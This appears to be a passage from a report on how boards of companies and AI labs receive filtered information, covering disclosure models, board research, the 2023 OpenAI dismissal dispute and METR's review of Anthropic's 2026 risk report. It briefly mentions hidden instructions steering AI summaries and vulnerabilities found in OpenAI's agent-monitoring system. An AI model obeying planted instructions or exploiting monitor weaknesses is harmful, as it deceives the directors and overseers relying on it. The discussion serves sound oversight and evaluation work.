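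To see how much this lets a manager hide, suppose a test result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, with higher results being safer. The manager has a result with probability q and wants the board's estimate to be as high as possible. The manager can show the result or stay silent, but can't falsify it.

If q = 0.5, then out of 1,000 managers, 500 have a result. If the board treated silence as neutral, it would estimate 50 for every silent manager, and everyone with a result below 50 would hide it. The silent group would then consist of 500 managers with no result, whose models average 50, and 250 with hidden results averaging 25. The whole group averages about 42, so a sensible board lowers its estimate to 42. Managers with results between 42 and 50 now do better by showing them.

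In Grossman's example this process continues until nothing stays hidden. Here it stops almost at once, because the 500 managers who really have no result keep the average up. It settles at a cut-off T, where the board's estimate after silence equals the lowest result worth showing:

T = [(1−q) × 50 + q × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1−q) + q × (T/100)]

The top line adds up the managers with no result, who average 50, and those hiding one, who average T/2. The bottom line is the share of managers who stay silent. The solution is

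T = 100 × (√(1−q) − (1−q)) / q

| Chance that the manager has a result | Results below this stay hidden | Managers who stay silent | Silent managers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | – |

Even when the board is 99% sure that a result exists, managers hide the worst results, about one in eleven. The board's estimates are right on average, but it can't tell which silent managers are hiding a result. If the board is only 50% sure that a result exists (q = 0.5) and releases any model with an estimate above 40, it will approve every model whose manager stays silent. Out of every 1,000 models overall, it would approve about 200 with a hidden result below 40.

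Honest managers suffer as well. With q = 0.99, a manager who really has no result gets an estimate of 9 instead of the fair 50, and cannot prove that the test never took place.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to someone who wants the board to stop a release. With q = 0.5, an employee who wants the estimate as low as possible would hide every result above about 59. A board that hears only from worried staff also gets filtered information.

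A lab can remove much of this problem by recording which tests it will run before anyone knows the results. The board then knows that every listed test should have a result, so any missing result needs an explanation. The manager can also prove that a test was cancelled if the record shows when and why. A list drawn up afterwards is much less useful, because the manager can leave out the failures.

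A manager could get round such a list by trying out tests privately and registering only those that the model passes. To prevent this, the directors or an external evaluator should help choose the tests, and the lab's computers should automatically log every run, including trials. The list also can't reveal a false score, but the example excludes false scores by assuming that managers never lie.

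The example may exaggerate how much managers hide. Smith cites estimates by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that managers forecast bad earnings more often than these models can explain. He suggests that managers want a reputation for openness, or fear lawsuits if bad news comes out late. These motives are probably weaker at an AI lab, because a bad safety result might never come out, while a company's earnings come out within months whatever the manager says.

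An independent source might also make managers volunteer less information. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024) modelled a company whose investors may get news from elsewhere, and found that such news replaces some of the manager's own disclosure. If the same happens inside a lab, staff might leave an awkward finding for the external evaluator to discover, and the evaluator might miss it. A board that hires an evaluator should therefore keep requiring full reports from its own managers.

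### What happens when companies add outside directors

It is hard to measure whether outside directors, meaning those who don't work for the company, improve its performance. A company may appoint more of them when it is already struggling, which would make them look harmful. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids much of this problem by using American rules from the early 2000s that forced some companies to add outsiders. Those companies changed their boards to comply with the rules, regardless of how well they were doing.

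The effect of adding outside directors depended on how hard it was to learn about the company. The researchers judged this mainly from stock analysts, for example by how many followed the company and how accurately they forecast its profits. Adding outsiders improved performance where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. The researchers suggest that poorly informed directors may push the firm into unprofitable strategies.

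This is good evidence that independence alone isn't enough, and it fits the theory that directors can't be useful without information. But the study measured companies' performance, not whether their boards learned of dangers. By that measure, outside directors who insisted on a safety check that reduced profit would have done badly.

The best evidence of what happens in boardrooms comes from minutes. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses about a year of minutes, dating from between 2007 and 2009, from each of a group of companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The companies ranged from a few dozen employees to more than 10,000. The researchers' own summary gives the number of companies as eleven, while NBER's digest of the working paper, *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), gives it as nine.

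About two thirds (67%) of the issues these boards discussed concerned supervising managers. The boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues and took some initiative on 8.1%. They disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. In 99% of cases they had only one option to consider.

In 63% of meetings, the boards did at least one of these things or didn't vote with the chief executive, so they weren't entirely passive. The low rate of disagreement could mean that directors approved whatever came to them, but it could also mean that chief executives dropped proposals they expected the board to reject, or settled objections before the meeting. Minutes also can't show what managers left out of the board's papers. Judges could tell what was missing from the Blue Bell minutes only because they knew from other records what the board should have heard.

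The 99% figure seems most worrying for decisions such as releasing a model. A board that sees one proposal can approve it, reject it or ask for more time, and the last two may feel like a vote against the chief executive. If the board papers also include options to delay or to release to a small group of users first, directors can choose a more cautious option without rejecting management's plan outright. They would also see the evidence managers used to rank the options.

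### Whether boards can monitor at all

Some researchers think that people expect too much of boards. *Are boards designed to fail?* (Boivie, Bednar and colleagues, 2016) treats a board as a group that has to obtain information, process it and share it among its members, and examines what gets in the way. The researchers report in an FM magazine article, *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*, that they examined almost 300 articles and identified ten barriers.

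The barriers concern individual directors, the board as a group and the company itself. For example, a director with a demanding job elsewhere has little time to read, and a large company produces more information than a part-time board can absorb. Ruth Aguilera, one of the researchers, blames how boards are set up, saying in Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?* that "we do not believe boards are naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent".

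The review makes a good case that close monitoring is difficult, but its title overstates the evidence. It didn't measure how often boards fail, and Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors help when information is easy to get. A part-time board probably can't follow everything in a large company, but it could follow one thing closely, such as the number of positive listeria tests, if somebody brings it the figures.

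### Directors who use AI to read board papers

Many directors now use AI to cope with the volume of papers. In 2026 Diligent, which sells software to boards, reported on a survey of 104 directors of American public companies. In the previous six months, 82% of them had used generative AI for board work, compared with 66% in September 2025. Roughly 30% had used it to summarise board books (the packs of papers for a meeting) or other meeting materials. More than half of the directors' companies (54%) had no guidance on using AI, and only 6% had a formal policy specifically for the board.

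A larger survey by NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, found similar levels of use. According to NHH's *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*, three quarters of the 777 active board members surveyed used AI in some form. NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* puts the use of AI to read ahead and summarise board materials at 40%. Most use was light, and only 19% of active users used AI at least weekly.

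Companies often don't know that this is happening. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports that most corporate governance professionals surveyed that spring were unsure whether their directors used such tools at all. Many directors may be using their own accounts. In a survey by another software vendor, OnBoard (2026), 58% of respondents used ChatGPT for board work and 53% used Microsoft's Copilot.

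The exact percentages are uncertain. Diligent surveyed 104 directors, so chance alone could move its 82% by about seven points either way, and directors who like AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Both vendors also have products to sell. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a large minority of directors now read AI summaries of at least some of their papers. The more important question is whether those summaries leave out facts that would have changed a decision, and the surveys provide much less evidence on that.

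*AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes a judgment by Australia's Federal Court on directors of the casino company Star Entertainment. The court objected to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on AI summaries without any agreed policy, though not to directors using AI to get through their papers. It also said that technology can't replace a director's judgment.

In a second Australian case, two directors who were also shareholders asked ChatGPT, rather than a lawyer, how to remove a third. ChatGPT cited a clause that did not exist in the company's constitution, a mistake the directors would have found by reading the document. The judge found that they had treated the third shareholder oppressively. Neely accepts that two cases are limited evidence, and neither court held a board liable for using a summary tool.

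Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that AI will help directors by narrowing the gap between what they know and what executives know. The argument has some merit. In Milgrom's model, managers can be selective partly because the reader can take in only a few items, and AI lets a director search all of them. A director could ask for every test that appeared in last quarter's papers but is missing from this quarter's, a search that might take a person a whole evening. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that some boards already use AI to challenge management.

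AI can't solve Dye's problem, however. If a manager left a test out of the board papers, an AI summary of them will omit it too, and the director may still feel better informed. AI summaries also create new risks. The AI may omit a crucial sentence, or someone may hide instructions in a document to steer the summary. A lab's directors might also use its new model to summarise the risk report on that same model.

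It therefore seems sensible for directors to use AI to find passages and generate questions, and then to read the passages themselves. They should also read in full the few pages on which a decision depends. For a model release, these would include the list of planned tests and an explanation for each missing result.

### How far this carries over to AI labs

Most of this research concerns ordinary companies and their profits. Duchin and colleagues relied on stock analysts, who may understand a lab's revenue well but know almost nothing about whether its models are dangerous. We can't work out from the study how many outside directors a lab should have, but it does give a lab reason to worry about appointing independent people who can't understand the tests and have nobody independent to explain them.

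Companies may not be choosing new directors with this in mind. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors of American public companies, 81% rated fitting in with the board's culture as very important when choosing a new director, but only 27% said the same of specialised expertise, for example in AI or cybersecurity. A director who fits in well may find it particularly hard to treat a colleague's silence as a sign of bad news.

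The findings from board minutes may also apply poorly to an AI lab, because they describe a few Israeli companies almost twenty years ago. Boards elsewhere may see more options or disagree more often. But a lab could easily check its own record by counting how many of its last twenty board papers offered a real alternative.

The disclosure models depend less on the industry, because they are based on what each side knows and wants. Labs also have an advantage over companies like Blue Bell, because labs run their tests on computers, which can record each test as it starts. A lab can therefore make it very hard to deny that a result exists. But agents can run thousands of tests cheaply, which gives a manager many more good results to choose from. The directors therefore need to know how many tests the lab ran as well as the scores in the summary.

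Adams and Ferreira's argument may apply especially strongly to labs, because a lab's chief executive may get little useful technical advice from part-time directors and stands to lose a great deal if they block a release. In the invented example, if the advice were worth 4 instead of 10, the chief executive would stop sharing information once doing so raised the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points instead of 25. A lab's board should therefore not count on the chief executive to volunteer bad news, and should make sure it can open the test records without the chief executive's permission.

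## OpenAI, 2023: the board's dispute with its chief executive over candour

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI concluded that their chief executive was not telling them enough for them to do their job, and dismissed him. Four days later the company agreed to take him back. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so we now know a good deal about what the directors had been told and by whom. The directors had good reason to feel badly informed, but much of the evidence that led them to act came from one other executive, and they seem to have checked little of it.

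A nonprofit board governed the whole company. Its six members were the chief executive, Sam Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired it; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

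The next day, the board said in a statement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Brockman lost his board seat as well. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor whose chief executive had offered to hire them all. Murati was the first to sign. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

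### How the complaints reached the board

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded its early work, later sued the company over its turn towards profit. At the trial in 2026, Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that the independent directors had discussed his concerns with him and then asked him to collect supporting screenshots (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever believed that the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent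 directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati, as did several claims in the text. OpenAI's lawyer went through some of these claims and asked Sutskever whether he had checked them.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else would have known | Did he ask them? |
|---|---|---|---|
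| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out | Murati, relaying a conversation with a colleague, Brad Lightcap | Lightcap | No |
| Brockman had left an earlier employer on bad terms | Murati | Brockman | No |
| Altman misreported a legal opinion about a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel | No |
| Altman retaliated against Murati for criticising him | Apparently Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two | No |
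| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | The colleague | Not stated |

The memo also suggested people for the directors to talk to. Sutskever didn't know whether the directors had talked to them, and recalled no discussion about it. He had not thought to contact the people he named, because he "fully believed" what Murati told him. He had learned nothing since that changed his mind about Altman, but he said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". If any of Murati's claims in the memo were wrong, Sutskever unknowingly passed false information to the directors.

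The directors also spoke to Murati themselves, and Toner testified that those conversations were a significant factor in the decision. This was better than relying on the memo alone because they could question her, but it did not give them a second source, since Sutskever had based much of the memo on her material.

It's unclear how long Sutskever had been collecting the evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the court he had gathered evidence for about a year. In his deposition, he said that he collected the screenshots when the directors asked. He also said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, while waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The timing matters because a longer period of collection would have given him more material to choose from.

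### The alleged omissions and the answers to them

Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. Field lists three subjects on which Altman allegedly lied or left things out: the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's safety processes, and his ownership of the company's startup fund.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She had already said this in a May 2024 interview, which Hetzner covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time of the launch, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about it. Her account agrees with Toner's, although she is hardly a neutral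 witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Altman doesn't seem to have answered this point specifically at the trial. He said more generally that he and the old board had suffered from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and he denied that they had fired him for lying. The disagreement is probably about why the directors weren't told about the launch. Altman may have wanted to keep them out of it, or thought it was too minor to bring to them.

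The complaint about safety reviews is more serious. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided that one new model did not need this review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (quoted in Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*). She did this call-back check correctly, by going to the person whose opinion Altman was reporting.

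The memo seems to describe the same episode, which concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo. By his deposition, Sutskever had realised he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another of the board's red flags.

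Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman and Kwon told her different things. But the board's public accusation was about what Altman said to the board. Directors could reasonably worry that a chief executive who misleads a colleague about a safety review will mislead them too, but that is an inference.

Altman again answered in general terms, telling the court that he disagreed with the witnesses who called him dishonest. OpenAI relies on an outside review, which found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. That finding doesn't rebut Murati, because a director can object to a false statement about a safety review without thinking that the model was dangerous. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, assumed that their version of events was true and argued that a board could not accept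 such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

Altman's fullest answer was about the startup fund. According to the live-blog summary by Lopatto and Field (2026), he said that he never received money from the fund and had held the controlling position temporarily. He was the only senior executive without shares in OpenAI, he said, and putting anyone else in the position would have had tax costs. This explains why he controlled the fund, but the complaint was that he had not been open about it. He also testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest, though that answer concerned his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. If he did tell the directors about the fund, an email or a board minute should show it.

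The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift from charity to business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board.

### What the outside review concluded

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

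WilmerHale found that the November statement had accurately described the old board's decision and reasons. It concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about safety, security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". The review also found that they had hurried the decision, without telling any key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters the review had found that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

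These findings don't establish whether Altman was honest with the board, which is the most important question. The directors could have lost trust in him either way. The summary doesn't cover whether he told them about the startup fund or misreported Kwon's opinion.

WilmerHale may have answered both questions in its full report, but OpenAI has not published it. The public is like a director who gets a summary without the primary evidence. The summary came from the committee that recommended keeping Altman. He testified that one of his main conditions for returning was a new board that "would work with me", according to a second report in The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the new directors he was asked about. The review may well have been thorough, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI could have published a finding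 on each allegation while keeping the names and documents confidential.

### How good the directors' evidence was

The directors' best evidence was their own experience. Each of them knew, without relying on a memo or a witness, whether Altman had told them about ChatGPT before its launch, and they could search their emails and minutes to make sure. This evidence also fits their statement, which accused Altman only of a lack of candour with the board.

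However, the directors had known about ChatGPT for almost a year without dismissing him. In the autumn of 2023 they received new evidence from Sutskever and Murati, which Toner said had materially advanced the directors' own concerns. This evidence was therefore decisive, although the directors had checked it less than the rest.

At the trial Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived people: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Each had some direct experience of Altman, but Sutskever got much of his information from Murati, and Toner and McCauley had both received his memo. Their combined testimony is therefore stronger evidence than one witness's would be, but much weaker than that of four independent witnesses.

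The directors could not rely on Altman's reports if he was withholding information, but the memo was also selective. Its author wanted Altman dismissed, and the directors had asked for screenshots that supported the author's case.

Suppose a chief executive sends senior colleagues 5,000 messages a year, and 1% of them look misleading when read alone. A critic could fill a long memo with screenshots of those 50 messages and leave out the other 4,950. An honest but careless chief executive might send as many misleading-looking messages as a dishonest one. To tell the difference, the directors needed to read whole conversations, chosen by someone with no stake in the outcome.

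Nearly everyone involved had some stake in the outcome. Murati stood to become interim chief executive, though Toner testified that Murati didn't want the post unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. Sutskever's memo complained that Altman had undermined him personally. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that, as Sutskever recalled it, criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Before she voted on Altman's future, he and Sutskever had discussed asking her to leave the board, an idea Sutskever had at one point supported. These interests are a good reason to have an outsider do the checking, though they don't suggest that anybody lied.

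### Whether more questions would have alerted Altman

Sutskever testified that he wanted secrecy because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Other directors might object to a wider inquiry for the same reason, since anyone they questioned could have warned Altman.

The fear was reasonable. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, so the vote would have been tied if one of them had changed sides. Altman had enough support from staff and Microsoft to reverse the decision within days, so with several weeks' warning he might have prevented it.

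But this argument doesn't justify skipping every check. There should have been a record of whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety board, and a director could have asked for a list of every model reviewed that year without mentioning Altman. The directors could have searched their own minutes for mentions of the startup fund. The memo claimed that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against Murati. Amodei could have given a first-hand account, although she had since left for Anthropic, a competitor.

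Murati had written a list of some of her complaints in September 2022 and apparently gave it to Altman, so asking about those would have told him little he didn't already know.

Speaking to Kwon would have been riskier, because he worked for Altman. An outside lawyer could have asked him about several releases at once, so that the disputed one did not stand out. A board could also prepare by having an outside lawyer interview every senior executive each year about how the chief executive deals with them. Because these interviews would be routine, they would not warn anyone that a dismissal was coming.

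The directors could have left Altman until last, then called him to a meeting, put the main claims to him and voted the same day. That would have given him hours to organise instead of weeks. A bare denial would have told them almost nothing, because innocent and guilty people both deny things. If he had instead given a specific answer, such as that he told the board about the fund in a particular email, they could have looked for the email before voting.

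The case for secrecy also ended once the board had voted. Yet Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to explain further. They may have feared a lawsuit, or wanted to protect Murati, since detailed examples would probably have identified her. But employees then had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that would not explain its decision.

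Murati did not help the board explain its decision. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and that she had wanted Altman to stay. She described her own concerns as "completely management related". Toner was less kind, saying of Murati, "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow". Either way, the directors had dismissed a chief executive based on information whose main source would not defend the decision in public. They could have discovered this before the vote by asking Murati whether she thought Altman should go, and whether she would repeat her account to the staff.

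Sutskever changed sides too. To keep the company from being destroyed, he signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He later said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

### What changed afterwards

When OpenAI published the review's findings in March 2024, it also announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees. Three new directors joined, and Altman returned to the board. The hotline lets employees raise concerns without depending on one executive to gather screenshots for another, but someone still has to investigate the reports.

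The board added a safety and security committee in May 2024, and Altman was one of its first members. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. The company restructured in October 2025 under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The terms kept the committee within the nonprofit and confirmed that it could halt a release. They also kept Kolter off the board of the for-profit company, but let him attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

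On paper, this committee can stop a release without the chief executive's agreement, but its access to information looks weaker. The managers who brief it choose what to include, as Boeing's managers did, and Kolter mostly hears what the same managers tell other directors when he attends the company's board meetings. The committee will discover another misreported legal opinion about a safety review only if it can question the lawyer and read the review records itself.

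## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: what an outside evaluator could check

Directors who can't read a lab's test records can have an outsider read them. Anthropic, the AI lab that makes Claude, allowed this for one part of its August 2026 risk report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read both the private and published versions of the report and found that Anthropic had expressed more confidence in the published one.

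That part of the report dealt with automated research, in which AI models do the work of AI researchers. If a lab's models help to build better models, dangerous abilities may arrive before the lab has safeguards for them, so Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' abilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than, say, a bigger supply of chips.

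### What the public version left out

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

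Anthropic's public sentence may well have honestly stated its best guess, but it was still a filtered input. Speed-ups of 1.2 and 1.97 are both "not yet" a factor of two, but only 1.97 is close to it. If Anthropic thought an estimate of 1.97 had a 60% chance of being too high, it would also have thought there was almost a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. Readers of the public version could not have inferred this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) accurately repeated that the company didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast, so its readers got the firmer wording too.

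In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. A board that asked only whether the risk was low would have heard the same answer from Anthropic and METR and missed their disagreement about the warning.

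In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, argued on 6 November that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones.

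Anthropic has not conceded that METR was right about July. The dates also don't prove that METR's review changed the company's mind, because lawyers at a company about to sell shares have their own reasons to worry about understating risks. Still, the public had the firmer August wording for almost three months before anyone outside the company could correct it.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

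METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and employees' use of AI. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

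The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These scores also make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress made a single jump and then continued at its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looks only at released models can make that argument. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

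Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark estimate of 1.9 times has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The summary at the top of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the range and gives only "around twice as quickly".

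In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure doesn't necessarily conflict with a doubling of overall progress, because progress depends on more than how fast researchers work.

Cotra's guess, with a lot of uncertainty, is that researchers' work would have to go about ten times as fast today to double the rate at which models' abilities improve. Those abilities depend on the computing power used in training and on the quality of the lab's methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computer time for experiments. If these matter equally and computer time grows at its old rate,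 researchers' work has to go four to nine times as fast, the square of two to three. Cotra's guess is higher than that because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

A manager could therefore tell a board that AI has made research 12 times faster, twice as fast, 1.4 times as fast or "not yet" twice as fast, and could defend each claim. Directors who hear any of these numbers should ask what has sped up and which period it is being compared with.

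### What each kind of access can catch

METR's other review of the August report drew on much less information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They published the review, which they called relatively lightweight, on 20 October, while their colleagues were still inside Anthropic. But they had agreed to the work under older terms and saw only the internal version of the report.

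An outside evaluator can learn a fair amount by reading a report closely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, with access to some non-public material, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and had answer options that were too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field supported that conclusion. METR said it would probably have disagreed without this evidence from outside the report.

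METR published that review in two versions, the original and one updated for changes Anthropic was planning to make, and told readers to use the original. This is good practice because if an evaluator publishes only after the lab has fixed its mistakes, readers won't learn about them.

| What the evaluator can use | What it can catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public report | Weak arguments, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence given | Doubts that the lab kept private |
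| The internal report | Differences between what the lab tells the public and what it tells itself | Results missing from both versions, and errors in the underlying data |
| The internal report, records and interviews | Summaries that don't match the records, progress in unreleased models, disagreement among staff | Records the lab doesn't hand over, and problems that nobody at the lab has noticed |
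| The models and systems themselves | Faults that nobody has written down | Faults that appear only in conditions the evaluator doesn't try |

METR needed only the internal report to calculate the 1.97, so a director with that report could have noticed the same gap in an afternoon. METR needed the records and interviews to judge whether the report's figures were reliable and to measure the acceleration itself.

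METR neither asked to test Anthropic's unreleased models nor was given the chance. Testing a system reveals different problems from reading documents about it. Bot Mutiny also mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. If the engineers who built the monitoring system didn't know about these weaknesses, the weaknesses would not have appeared in their documents.

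Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude, review its assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by pointing out Claude's conflict of interest. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and disclosed that senior people at the company had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. Anthropic published all this and called the criticisms fair.

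The criticisms are useful, since Anthropic had little reason to invent them. But a Claude model is not an independent source, because Anthropic trained it and chose what it read. If Claude had found nothing wrong, that should have reassured directors very little.

### Why Anthropic removed evidence, and what it cost

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

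Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This reason is commercial, but it is also reasonable on safety grounds, because publishing ways to do research faster would speed up every lab that read them. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors. Attackers also target evaluators' own computers. METR reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

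However, a lab could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Claude's review includes a case of this kind. Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude judged among the most informative about the models' alignment, and Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account instead.

There is little sign that Anthropic used redaction to protect itself from METR's main finding. It let METR publish the awkward conclusion that the threshold had plausibly been crossed, but removed much of the support for it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than its public one. If so, the redactions made the acceleration look less certain than it looked to METR. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't reinterpret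 evidence they can't see.

METR's most useful right was to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what, which is more than a board usually knows when a manager leaves a result out of a summary. They can also compare reports. METR could say in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where noted, whereas in November readers had to take much more on trust.

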